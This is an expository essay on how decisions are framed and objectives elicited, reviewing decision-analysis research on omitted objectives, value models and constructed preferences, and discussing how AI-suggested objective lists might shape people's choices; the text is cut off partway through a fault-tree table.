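# Problem formulation and objective setting in decisions made with AI

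## What it means to formulate a decision

Problem formulation is the part of decision making in which a person or an organisation settles what question to decide, within what limits and by what objectives, before comparing any options. Decision analysts have studied it most closely. Their field began in the early 1960s, when researchers started to apply decision theory to complicated real problems. According to *Academic coaching and decision analysis*, an article on whether to pursue an academic career, the analyst tries to make an opaque problem transparent rather than give the client an answer to follow blindly. Until recently, whoever faced a decision formulated it themselves, with a consultant's help if they could afford it. AI systems now do parts of this work, and breaking down an ordinary decision helps to show which parts.

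### The parts of a decision

Suppose someone holds two job offers. The frame is what the person treats as open, what they treat as fixed, and whose interests count. If the frame is "which of these two offers?", then staying in the present job and asking for a better role there are already excluded. The objectives are what the person wants to achieve by choosing, and analysts tend to write each one as a verb and an object, so that "money" becomes "maximize my salary". The options (usually called "alternatives" in the literature) are the things the person could do. Information is what the person knows or believes about each option, such as the likely hours or the odds that the firm survives. Trade-offs are the rates at which the person would give up some of one objective for more of another. The choice comes last. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) divides a decision slightly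 differently, with separate places for sound reasoning and for commitment to action, on the ground that an intention nobody acts on has little practical value.

Analysts broadly agree that framing the decision comes first. The Decision Education Foundation, which teaches these methods to individuals, warns in *Process for Making Quality Decisions* that if the frame is wrong the remaining steps "may be useless". It adds that the order of the middle steps matters little, because people repeat them until they gain nothing more.

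There is less agreement about where formulation ends. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, divides a decision into a front end and a back end. In a guide for managers, Keeney (2021) puts the statement of the decision, the objectives and the options in the front end, and the forecasting of consequences and weighing of options in the back end. In *Recent advances in applying decision science to managing national forests*, Marcot, Thompson and colleagues (2012) end formulation one step earlier. Their "problem structuring" stage covers the frame, the objectives and the criteria for measuring them, but leaves the options to the analysis stage. Their reason is that structuring is mainly the decision maker's job, since it reflects values and legal context, whereas scientists can estimate consequences without sharing anyone's values.

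The narrower boundary is more useful for asking what an AI system has taken over, because it separates what a person wants from what would happen. Formulation therefore means the frame and the objectives, with the options on the border. Marcot and colleagues acknowledge that this border is imprecise. A manager facing a disease in a wildlife herd may hold strong values against culling and so never list it as an option, in which case the frame excludes culling before anyone compares it with the alternatives.

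Small changes in wording can greatly change how a decision is framed. In the lecture slides *Improving Your Decision-Making*, Keeney contrasts "decide whether or not to visit your grandmother next weekend" with "decide when to visit your grandmother the next four months". Someone who asks only about next weekend can find a decent reason to stay home every time and never go. "Decide whether to select company X as our supplier" has a different fault because it leaves out what happens if the answer is no, so there is nothing to compare company X with.

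### Means and ends

A fundamental objective is one that a person wants for its own sake in the decision at hand, while a means objective is wanted only because it helps to achieve another. The same words can describe either kind, depending on the person's reasons. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of "increase my knowledge" in a decision about further study. This is a means objective for someone who takes the course only to get a pay rise, but a fundamental objective for someone who enjoys knowing the subject.

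The usual way to tell means objectives from fundamental ones is to ask why an objective matters. Keeney's slightly more mechanical test is to take the objectives in pairs and ask whether achieving one affects how far you achieve the other. Maximizing sales serves income, and maximizing income serves profit, so of these three only profit is fundamental. In his slides, he applies this test to 23 objectives for a cancer patient choosing a treatment. Fourteen are means, even "get all the cancer", which matters because it lowers the chance of an early death. Lowering that chance is a fundamental objective, as are limiting pain, avoiding worry and sparing the family inconvenience.

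Keeney argues that options should be compared using only fundamental objectives, because including means objectives as well counts the same benefits twice. How much this distorts the comparison depends on how the objectives are combined.

### The value model

The standard way of adding up is the additive value model, a formula that scores each option by how well it does on each objective:

V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x)

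Here x is an option, vᵢ(x) is its score on objective i, usually from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and wᵢ is the weight of that objective. The weights add up to 1. According to the textbook chapter *Modelling preferences*, this formula is by far the most common in practice. To set the weights, an analyst may ask the client to imagine an option that scores worst on every objective, then say which objective they would most like to move from worst to best, and how much the other moves are worth compared with that one.

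Suppose the person choosing between the two job offers cares equally about pay and prestige. Offer A scores 0.9 on pay and 0.7 on prestige, while Offer B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Now suppose the person forgot to include family time, which matters to them just as much as pay or prestige.

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Prestige | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Value on pay and prestige alone | **0.80** | 0.70 |
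| Family time, if A means long hours | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Value on all three | 0.60 | **0.77** |
| Family time, if the hours are similar | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Value on all three | **0.73** | 0.70 |

Forgetting to consider family time changes which job a person picks if job A has long hours, but not if the jobs have similar hours. Leaving out an objective is an error in the list of objectives, but it leads to a wrong decision only when including it would change the choice.

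Without family time, A leads by 0.10. If family time takes a share w of the total weight and B does better on it by an amount d, then B overtakes A when w × d is greater than (1 − w) × 0.10. In the long-hours case, d is 0.7, and B wins if family time has more than an eighth of the weight. In the similar-hours case, d is 0.1, and B wins only if family time has more weight than pay and prestige combined. So an omission matters most when the options differ sharply on the missing objective, the objective is important, and their scores are close without it.

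Double counting works the other way, by giving extra weight to an objective already on the list. In the long-hours case, B wins by 0.77 to 0.60. Now suppose the person adds "afford a bigger house" and "pay off my loans" as two further objectives of equal weight. If both are things that pay would buy, each gets the same scores as pay, and A leads again by 0.72 to 0.70. The jobs haven't changed, but pay now holds three fifths of the weight instead of a third.

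The model has its own assumptions. One is preferential independence, which Morton treats as critical to the method in *Multiattribute value elicitation*. Roughly, it means that how someone ranks job offers on pay and prestige should not depend on the level of family time the offers share. A person who would take prestige over pay in a relaxed job but pay over prestige in a gruelling one violates this assumption. Another assumption concerns strength of preference. If people score options by judging how much better one salary is than another, those judgements have to behave like measurements. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds published papers that use preferential independence to justify adding up the scores without mentioning this second requirement.

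A more ordinary objection is that adding scores lets a good score make up for a terrible one. The British civil service's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* notes that some methods are designed for cases where strength on one criterion cannot make up for weakness on another, and that a partial fix within the additive approach is to set a minimum and drop any option below it. Someone who will not accept less than 0.3 on family time would drop offer A before adding any scores. Setting that minimum is also part of formulating the decision, and the person can do it only if they have thought of family time.

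### The right answer to the wrong question

Statisticians call a failure at this stage an error of the third kind. The first two kinds are finding an effect that is not there and missing one that is. Kimball (1957) added the third in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, describing it as giving the right answer to the wrong problem, a definition he called "almost ludicrous." Kimball worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and his cases come mostly from his experience advising scientists.

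In one case, an engineer brings a busy statistician a list of 19 particle sizes, running from 25.6 down to 0.7, and asks how to estimate the mean and variance when his method cannot detect anything smaller. The statistician gives him a paper on samples with one end cut off, and both are satisfied. The engineer later finds that one of his results falls far outside the range of the table he needs. The paper's method did not apply because his numbers were not a random sample of particles. He had let the material settle in a liquid and calculated, at a series of times, what percentage of the particles were larger than a certain diameter. The diameters he listed were fixed by the timing, while the percentages varied by chance and needed a different method. In another case, a researcher asks over the telephone how to compare two correlations and gets a sound textbook answer. It is wrong for him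 because his two correlations share a variable, which he had not thought to mention.

Kimball blamed poor communication, usually on both sides. He also recognized that his evidence was limited, because people hear only about the errors of this kind that someone catches. This makes it impossible to tell how common they are, which is still a problem.

Later writers extended the idea from statistics to decisions in general. A paper in *Management Science*, *Dialectical Decision Theory*, defined the third kind of error as solving the wrong decision problem, and proposed to reduce it by setting conflicting views of the problem against each other. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, then tried to quantify it as the chance that someone has solved a different problem from the one that needed solving. They proposed to estimate this probability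 by varying how one conceives the problem across a set of basic representations and seeing how the value of the problem's state changes. This notion is more general than Kimball's, since a person working alone can commit the error. It is also harder to use, because the calculation requires a set of rival representations, and the right one may not be among them.

People conclude from this work that later steps cannot repair a wrong question, and in one sense that is true. The person with two job offers could research salaries for a month and score pay exactly right, but family time would still be missing from the total. A later step can, however, expose a wrong question. Kimball's engineer went back across the corridor because his arithmetic broke down. The dangerous cases are those in which the arithmetic works and so gives no sign that the question is wrong.

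Some statisticians take the claim further. John Tukey famously said that an approximate answer to the right question is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one. Hand, a statistician writing in a professional bulletin, says he has never been entirely convinced, and that such lines have the ring of soundbites. His doubt has some basis, since a very rough answer to the right question can be useless, and a precise answer to a related question can be good enough, as it was when the two jobs had similar hours. How often formulation decides the outcome is an empirical question, and people quote Tukey with more confidence than the evidence supports.

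Keeney tells a business version of the same story. A company's expensive new product loses sales in a recession, and a marketing study finds that the lost customers thought the price was too high. The manager concludes that she must cut production costs. Her team does so, and sales hold for six months, but then the loyal customers leave too because the quality has fallen. Within a year the product fails. Keeney argues that she should have asked how to make the product more profitable, which would have let her consider advertising, better quality or even a higher price. The example illustrates the point well but is weak evidence, because the company is anonymous, the diagnosis came after the failure, and nobody knows whether the broader question would have saved the product.

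### Starting from objectives

Keeney calls his remedy value-focused thinking and sets it out in *Value-focused thinking* (1992). He thinks most people decide backwards. When something goes wrong, they think of a solution and take it if it looks adequate. If they ever work out what they wanted, they do so only to judge the options they already have. His article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, gives the example of air pollution standards. The people who draw up rival standards tend to compare them by parts per million of various pollutants. If they had asked the people affected what they cared about, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs, and would have seen parts per million as a means.

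The method reverses the order by setting objectives before looking for options. The decision maker states the decision, lists everything they care about in it, turns each item into an objective and separates means from ends. They then look for options by asking what would serve each objective in turn. Means objectives should stay out of the scoring, but they are good prompts for ideas at this stage. The person who has written down "maximize time with my family" might ask firm A for two days a week at home. If that raises A's score on family time from 0.2 to 0.8, A beats B by 0.80 to 0.77, and the winning option was not on offer when the decision began.

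Keeney tried this on a larger scale after the September 11 attacks, in a workshop on evacuating tall buildings. More than thirty specialists first wrote down every improvement they could think of, 221 in all. They then listed their objectives, which Keeney and two colleagues condensed into nineteen. Using these, the specialists produced another 179 ideas, including some that were new to the group and that it rated highly. There was no comparison group that kept brainstorming for another day without the objectives, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them.

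Keeney's "values first" approach also allows people to go back and forth between objectives and options. His prompts for finding objectives include imagining a perfect option and a terrible one and asking what is good or bad about each. People often learn what they want by looking at something concrete. He objects to letting the first few options that turn up determine which objectives people consider.

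### Where an AI system can enter

An AI system can take part in formulation in three distinct ways, and they leave the person with quite different amounts of control.

An AI system can define the question by turning a vague concern into something precise enough to compute or investigate. A firm worried about losing staff may end up with a statistical model that estimates who will resign within a year. The model's prediction target then becomes the question, whether or not it was what worried the firm. The person usually receives the result as a starting point and has little occasion to argue with it, unlike Kimball's engineer, who had a second conversation.

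An AI system can propose objectives for a decision. Someone with two job offers can ask a language model what people in that position tend to care about, and the list may well include family time. This is useful because Bond and colleagues found that people left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. The person can cross items off the list, but still has to decide which are ends in themselves and how much each one matters.

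An AI system can also set subgoals, the intermediate results a plan calls for next. For example, it might tell the job-seeker to get a higher offer from firm B by Friday. A subgoal resembles a means objective, but the system can give it without stating the end it serves. Someone may carry it out well without knowing whether the plan aims at pay, prestige or getting home by six.

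## Students and executives who left out half of their own objectives

How much an AI system can add by proposing objectives depends on how many a person would have thought of alone. Decision researchers had generally assumed that anyone who knew the subject could write down what they wanted, though Benjamin Franklin wrote in a 1772 letter that hard decisions are hard because the reasons for and against are never all in mind at once. Bond and colleagues knew of no earlier research on whether people could list their own objectives, so they ran three studies with business students and added a case from a software company.

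### How the studies worked

In all three studies, participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about thirty, which the experimenters had put together. Next they matched each objective on their own list to any ticked one that meant the same thing. Finally they judged how important the ticked objectives were.

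The main result comes from matching the objectives each participant ticked against those they had already written. A ticked objective with a match counts as self-generated, and one without a match counts as recognized. If the person with two job offers had written only "good salary" and "respected firm", and then ticked pay, prestige and family time, they would have two self-generated objectives and one recognized one.

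Participants matched their written objectives to the ones they had ticked, so the experimenters did not have to guess what a vague phrase meant. One written objective could match several ticked ones, and participants matched generously. One student matched having a multicultural group of coworkers to having opportunities to interact with senior managers. Bond and colleagues accepted all such matches, and they think their figures therefore make people's own lists look more complete than they were. Matching could also make a list look less complete than it was, because a student who wrote "career" and matched it to only one of several career items would seem to have forgotten the others.

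### What the students left out

The first participants were full-time MBA students from eight universities on the American East Coast, who filled in the forms at a charity event for a $5 donation each. They imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school and listed what would matter in the choice. All had already made this choice, which should have made the task easier. Of 84 students, 62 completed the forms correctly. On average, they had listed 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and missed 7.6.

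The students then ranked their ten most important objectives. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of their top five, and 10 percent had missed the most important one. Still, they were less likely to miss important objectives than the rest. Recognized objectives made up 56 percent of everything they ticked but only 28 percent of their top fives.

One problem is that participants ranked the objectives right after matching them. They knew which ones were their own and may have ranked those higher out of pride, or they may have noticed how many they had missed and ranked the missed ones higher. Bond and colleagues therefore added a delay in the second study. Executives in a weekend MBA programme circled their ten most important objectives on the day and ranked them by e-mail about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written. This time 35 percent had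 missed their most important objective and 79 percent at least one of their top five.

Bond and colleagues take the worse result as a sign that the first study made its participants look better than they were. That may be right, but the participants changed as well as the timing, and the executives had written fewer objectives, 5.9 against 7.4. The delay also applied to only part of the judgement, because the executives still picked their top ten immediately after matching. On average, recognized objectives made up 7.7 of the 14.3 that an executive ticked, but at most 3.8 of the ten they circled. The executives' own objectives were much more likely to be circled, but it is unclear from the delayed ranking whether that was because they mattered more.

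The third study addressed two other possible explanations for the missed objectives, that the decision was in the past and that people were in a hurry to leave. Bond and colleagues invited about 250 first-year MBA students while most of them were interviewing for summer internships, and excluded anyone who had already chosen one. Thirty-three took part and 28 finished. They spent a week thinking about what they wanted from an internship, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to ask other people. Even so, they thought of an average of 6.8 of the objectives they later ticked and missed 7.9. About five days after ticking, they rated each objective from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important). Those they had thought of averaged 7.4, and those they had missed averaged 6.8.

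| | Full-time MBA students | Executive MBA students | Internship seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Business school, already chosen | Business school, already chosen | Summer internship, not yet chosen |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
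| How they judged importance | Ranked at once | Ranked a week later | Rated about five days later |

Bond and colleagues argue that if participants had simply been lazy, those who wrote the fewest objectives should have recognized the most. In the first study, the correlation between the number written and the number recognized was instead slightly positive, at 0.18, and not statistically significant.

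Someone who makes little effort could write few objectives and also tick few. The internship seekers are better evidence that laziness wasn't the cause, because they had a week and a real choice to make.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its existence. If a rating of importance worked as a weight in the value model, the objectives the internship seekers missed would carry slightly more than half of the total weight (7.9 × 6.8 against 6.8 × 7.4). But weights also depend on how much the options differ on each objective. The calculation also treats every item as a separate end. The internship list includes a better résumé, useful contacts and greater appeal to future employers, which for many students are all means to the same job. Thinking of the résumé might have given a student who wrote "get a good job after graduation" more ideas, but it shouldn't be scored as a separate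 objective.

Bond and colleagues did not separate means from ends, so their results do not show how many of the missing objectives were fundamental. They acknowledge that they also measured only the lists, not the decisions that followed.

The figure of one half depends on the length of the master list, so it is not a constant of human psychology. A list of ten would leave people little to recognize, and a list of a hundred would probably leave them more. The studies support the looser claim that people with knowledge, time and a reason to care still omit objectives they later call important. All of the participants were business students, though *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019) starts from the same difficulty among people consulted on public decisions.

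### Seagate Software

The company case came from Keeney's consulting work. In 1993 Seagate Technology was the world's largest maker of disc drives, with revenues of $3 billion a year. Its chairman and chief executive, Al Shugart, also wanted a software business, so Seagate bought about a dozen firms to create one. Steve Luczo, whom Seagate had hired from the investment bank Bear Stearns, had to turn them into a single company. In 1995 he began working with Keeney to identify the new company's objectives.

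Keeney gave 12 executives, including Shugart, Luczo and several former owners of the acquired firms, far more help than the students had received. He talked to each for about an hour, first letting them describe their hopes and plans and noting anything that implied an objective. He then asked about areas they had barely touched, such as what the company wanted for its customers or for society, and what they hoped to gain personally. Afterwards he sent each of them a written list of their objectives, with a draft diagram of how these contributed to one another, and invited corrections and additions.

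Keeney combined the lists into 39 specific objectives in eight categories. The average executive had named 14 of the 39, or 36 percent. The shortest list had 8 and the longest had 23, the only list to cover more than half. No more than nine of the twelve executives named any one objective. Seven named significant profits, and only one named being a good corporate citizen.

When Keeney showed the managers the combined list, they agreed that it represented what Seagate Software wanted. Luczo later wrote to him that it "clearly indicated the common purpose we held". The company then used the objectives as a basis for drafting its vision and mission statements, according to Keeney's own article on the case, *Developing a Foundation for Strategy at Seagate Software* (1999).

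The Seagate case answers the complaint that outsiders wrote most of the master list in the student studies, because every objective on Seagate's list came from one of the executives. Bond and colleagues say that the executives "later recognized" all 39 as relevant, but their evidence is a group consensus. The executives did not tick or rate the objectives individually. An executive can easily agree in a meeting that the company should recognize achievement, particularly when the list comes from his colleagues and chairman. If he privately cared about only 28 of the 39, he would have named half of his objectives rather than 36 percent.

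The executives were also answering a broader question than the students, about what a whole company should achieve over several years. People who do different jobs will emphasize different things when they answer it. The case is therefore good evidence that one executive's list is a poor guide to what the leadership as a group will endorse, but weaker evidence that each executive had forgotten two thirds of what they personally wanted.

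### Did the list remind people or change them?

The term "recognized objective" implies that a person who ticks an objective on a list already had it. The main objection to the studies is that some participants may have acquired the objective by reading the list. Keeney's article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes his method as a way to "uncover hidden objectives", but many psychologists doubt that people always have hidden objectives to uncover.

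Their doubts go back to experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. People would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. If choosing and pricing both measure what a person wants, they should rank the bets the same way. In *The construction of preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. He asked in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different rankings.

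Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the person asking the questions helps to build a set of values instead of just uncovering one. They therefore propose a "building code" of guidelines for avoiding faults in the process. On this view, some ways of constructing a preference can be better than others, even if no finished preference existed beforehand.

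The reversals show that people's trade-offs are unstable. They don't directly show that people construct their objectives, since someone whose price for a bet depends on how you ask still wants money both times. But people tick an objective when it seems to matter enough, so if the way of asking can raise an objective's weight, it can also lead people to tick a minor one they would otherwise have left out.

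In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson offer a possible explanation. They argue that people work out what they prefer by putting a series of questions to their own memory, usually without noticing, and that the answers depend on what has recently come to mind. In one experiment they describe, people shopped for a couch on a website. Some first saw a page with a background of blue sky and clouds, which an earlier test had shown to bring comfort to mind. They were more likely than the others to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. The shoppers presumably liked comfort already, and the clouds reminded them of it.

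Their account also explains the omissions. Recalling one thing can temporarily block the recall of related things, just as hearing your old telephone number can stop you from remembering the new one. A student who starts by listing career objectives may find it harder to think of personal ones, even if the personal ones matter a great deal. This supports Bond and colleagues, since people can leave an objective off their list and still value it.

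But Weber and Johnson also describe cases in which asking has lasting effects. Research found that people who had answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a computer were about a third more likely to buy one over the following months. Weber and Johnson conclude that researchers can induce "false preferences", much as they can induce false memories. In their view, preferences are neither completely fixed nor built from nothing on each occasion.

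A list can also change people's answers more innocently, by giving them information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that people in experiments often face unfamiliar choices and sensibly look for clues in how the experimenter presents them. A prospective student who sees alumni support on a master list can infer that somebody who knows about business schools thinks it is worth considering, and might tick it for that reason without ever having thought about it before. This student has learned something, which is different from being reminded or tricked.

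### What the checks can rule out

Bond and colleagues anticipated a simpler version of the objection, that people ticked extra objectives to appear thorough. They reply that the participants were anonymous, so they had nobody to impress, and that people who add objectives for show would be unlikely to rate them as highly important.

The internship study also included two comparison items in the final ratings. One was a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", which was not on the master list and had not been written down by any participant. It averaged 2.9 out of 9. The other was a baseline objective, improving one's communication skills, which was on the master list but had been ticked by only five participants. It averaged 4.7. The recognized objectives averaged 6.8, so the students were not giving high marks to everything.

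However, the bogus objective appeared only at the rating stage, so the study cannot show how many students would have ticked it on the master list. When they rated it, they were comparing an unfamiliar item with ones they had selected several days earlier. Most of them had also already passed over the baseline objective. Reasonably consistent people would give high ratings to the items they had ticked and low ratings to the rest, even if they had acquired some of the ones they ticked from the list.

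Anonymity has a similar limit. It removes the wish to impress other people, but it doesn't stop someone from reading "helps me develop my leadership skills" and sincerely deciding that they want this. The participants may not have been fully anonymous either. In the second and third studies the experimenters e-mailed them individual lists of their own objectives, so somebody must have been able to match answers to addresses.

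The best evidence that people already had the objectives they left out comes from a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010). In one of its experiments, most students learned that people usually miss many of their objectives, and then tried to add more before they saw any master list. They rated the additions about as highly as their first ideas (7.23 against 7.28). A list could not have suggested those objectives, so at least some important ones are missing from people's first attempts. But someone who feels pressed to produce more objectives may invent some on the spot. The paper allows for both possibilities, since it describes people as either recalling objectives or constructing them from more general knowledge.

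A better test would look for evidence that people held an objective before they saw the list. The executives in the second study had all chosen a business school. If an executive ticked "geographic location" after leaving it off their own list, the experimenters could have asked whether they had turned down a school because it was too far away. An objective that had already led someone to reject a school is unlikely to be new. It would also help to add several plausible but bogus objectives to the master list and count how often people ticked them. Without such evidence, the studies show that people endorse many objectives they had not listed, but not how many of these they held beforehand. The recognized objectives are probably a mixture, with "compensates me well" more likely to have been remembered and "helps me decide what courses and skills I need to develop next year" more likely to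 have been suggested by the list.

### When an AI writes the list

For a student with a paper form, the difference may not matter much. If someone reads a list, considers for the first time how a job would affect their family, and decides this is important, they are not worse off because the thought is new. People get many of their values from other people.

The difference matters more when an AI system writes the list. If lists only remind people of objectives they already have, a good list is a complete one, and irrelevant items are easy to cross out. If lists also help to create what people want, whoever writes the list influences the decision. Crossing items out is then a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the list has already influenced the person's sense of what is relevant.

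A small influence can change the decision. When offer A means long hours, giving family time just over an eighth of the weight is enough to tip the choice to offer B. Suppose the person ticks family time because a language model suggested it, and gives it a fifth of the weight because it seems like something they ought to care about. They will then take offer B. The model has saved them from a mistake if they cared about family time all along, but otherwise it has changed which job they take.

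The items on a language model's list also come from a different source. The experimenters drew on their own analysis, former MBA students and the participants' answers, and Seagate's list came entirely from its executives, so readers could assume that most of the items had mattered to somebody in a similar position. A language model can produce an objective that sounds just as reasonable even if nobody in that position has held it, much like the bogus objective about mentoring. Its presence on the list may therefore be very weak evidence that it matters. A single model could also suggest similar objectives to far more people than the few hundred students who see an experimenter's list, so any slant in its suggestions would push them all the same way.

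Bond, Carlson and Keeney advise people to write their own objectives before consulting a ready-made list, mainly because the attempt shows them how difficult the task is and takes little time. If people partly construct their objectives, another reason is that the first list records what they wanted before anyone made suggestions. The person with two job offers can then see that they thought of pay and prestige themselves and that the model suggested family time, and can ask whether they have ever given anything up for family time.

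## What examples, categories and incomplete lists do to people's thinking

Writing your own objectives before reading anyone else's is worthwhile only if reading theirs first would make your own list worse. Whether it would depends partly on why people leave objectives out. In a 2010 follow-up to the omission studies, Bond and colleagues considered two explanations, that people stop thinking too soon or that they think about only part of the decision.

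### Shallow thinking and narrow thinking

In an initial study, 94 students imagined buying a poster for their room and wrote down what mattered to them in choosing one. They then ticked the relevant items on a list of 36, such as "lifts my mood", and explained why they had missed some of them at first. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about 36 percent described shallow thinking, for example "not thinking it through". About 49 percent described narrow thinking, like the student who "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". The rest could not put their objectives into words, saw no need for them or had not understood the task.

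These answers are weak evidence about why the students missed things. It is hard to know why something didn't occur to you, and the experimenters had told the students that people are often surprised by how much they miss, which invited them to find a fault in their thinking.

Bond and colleagues therefore went back to the data from the omission studies and sorted each master list into four categories of related objectives. For internships, the categories included developing professional skills and psychological benefits. They ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had thought of in each, then compared these numbers with what they would expect if the student had thought of the same share of every category. Among the full-time MBA students, the top category held 2.60 objectives, compared with an expected 1.84, and the bottom category held 0.58, compared with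 an expected 1.36. The other two studies showed the same pattern.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that people dwell on one or two categories, because ranking each student's categories from fullest to emptiest produces much of the pattern by itself. A student's fullest category will usually hold more than an even share, just as the highest of four dice will usually beat the average roll. If a student ticks 14 objectives, three or four in each category, and had thought of six of them at random, the fullest category will hold about 2.5 of the six on average and the emptiest about 0.6, which is close to what Bond and colleagues found. Students may well think narrowly, but a fair test would have to compare them with simulated students who think of objectives at random, ranked in the same way.

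Research on memory gives better reasons to expect narrow thinking. People who hear a jumbled list of words tend to recall related words together, which suggests that one memory leads more easily to related memories than to others. Someone planning a factory might start with building costs, move on to regulatory delays, and never consider whether there will be room to expand in ten years.

### Category names and sample objectives

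Naming the other clusters should help people who get stuck in one. In the first of three experiments, 20 doctoral students in business listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, a choice most of them had yet to make. The next page had five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", with space to add more objectives, and the students added another 4.5 on average. About a week later, those who had added objectives rated them almost as important as their first ones (7.3 against 7.7 out of 9).

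Some of the additions were probably old objectives in new words. When the students matched their lists to a master list, the additions covered only 2.9 objectives that their first attempt had missed. The study also had no comparison group that got a second page without headings, and a second attempt can help by itself. In a memory experiment from the 1960s, people who tried three times to recall a word list between readings learned it about as fast as people who reread it before every attempt. They recalled many of the words they had seemed to forget when they simply tried again.

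In the second experiment, 158 MBA students at an orientation event imagined that they had not yet chosen a school and had one attempt to list their objectives on one of three forms. One had blank lines, another had category headings such as "personal costs", and the third began with four sample objectives.

| | Blank lines | Category names | Four sample objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives listed | 9.2 | 12.7 | 12.2, or 10.45 after adjustment |
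| Missed, then ticked on the master list | 7.9 | 7.9 | 10.8 |

The third group's count needs adjusting because that group was given four objectives. Students with blank lines thought of 2.24 of those four on average, so Bond and colleagues subtracted the other 1.76. That left 10.45, which was not reliably more than 9.2.

Students given category names wrote longer lists, but they later recognized as many missed objectives as students given blank lines, so their lists were no more complete. A heading like "professional costs" may prompt someone to list tuition and lost salary separately instead of writing "cost". This helps them think clearly about the decision, but they haven't discovered a new concern.

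The sample objectives seem to have done some harm. Bond and colleagues explain this by part-list cueing, a finding from memory research that seeing some items from a list can make the others harder to recall. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words, and those who then get some of the words as a hint often recall fewer of the rest than people who get no hint. Psychologists disagree about why, and the title of a 1984 article called the effect "a persisting enigma". One possible cause is the blocking that Weber and Johnson describe, in which one memory gets in the way of related ones.

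The four samples were school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing course. Three concerned the school's standing, so a student might well have kept thinking about prestige and forgotten about location or family. Bond and colleagues did not test a more varied set, which might have worked better.

The figure of 10.8 may also exaggerate the harm. The four samples were already on the form, so students who did not count them as their own would appear to have missed them when they ticked them on the master list. Students with blank lines had thought of 2.24 of the four, so this could explain most of the gap of 2.9 between the groups. Bond and colleagues do not say how they handled these cases. It is safer to conclude that the samples gave no measurable help.

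### Telling people how much they have missed

In the third experiment, Bond and colleagues tried to make people think for longer. As a course assignment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for a summer internship. They listed 6.39 on average, then tried again with one of six sets of instructions.

The simplest prompt was for participants to review their list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much extra effort. After the warning, one prompt had only a request for more objectives, three set a target, and one offered four category names.

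| Instructions for the second attempt | Objectives added | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, add any | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, add any, with category names | 3.56 | 81.4% |

Asking people to check their list barely helped, since four out of five added nothing. The warning produced most of the gain. It didn't mention internships, so students could not have taken objectives from it, and the simplest explanation is that they had stopped too early the first time. Higher targets led students to add more objectives, but with diminishing success, and those asked for nine added fewer than five. Adding category names to the warning gave no reliable gain over the warning alone, even though narrow thinking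 was the more common complaint among the poster buyers.

Having already chosen an internship made no difference either. The 141 students who had chosen one listed about as many objectives as the 154 who had not, and added about as many. Apparently, having just made a decision doesn't help people list what mattered in it.

The experiment's main weakness is that it counts the objectives students added instead of measuring what they still missed under each set of instructions. Students told to find six more objectives as part of their coursework will try to find six, and some may split old ones to reach that number. The high ratings they gave the additions don't rule this out. Bond and colleagues also found that students still recognized many more objectives on the master list after the warnings. The researchers suggest that people aim to roughly double their first list, which is a sensible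 rule of thumb for someone without a master list to consult.

### Causes missing from a diagram

The warning in the internship experiment told people that about half of their list was missing. Older experiments on fault trees suggest that a vaguer warning may have little effect. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Engineers use it to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied what happens when some branches are missing.

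*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports average estimates from a study of why a car fails to start. College students saw a tree with branches for types of cause and one for "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each. One group saw six types of cause, and two other groups saw only three. All the students read that the categories probably did not cover every possibility.

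| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

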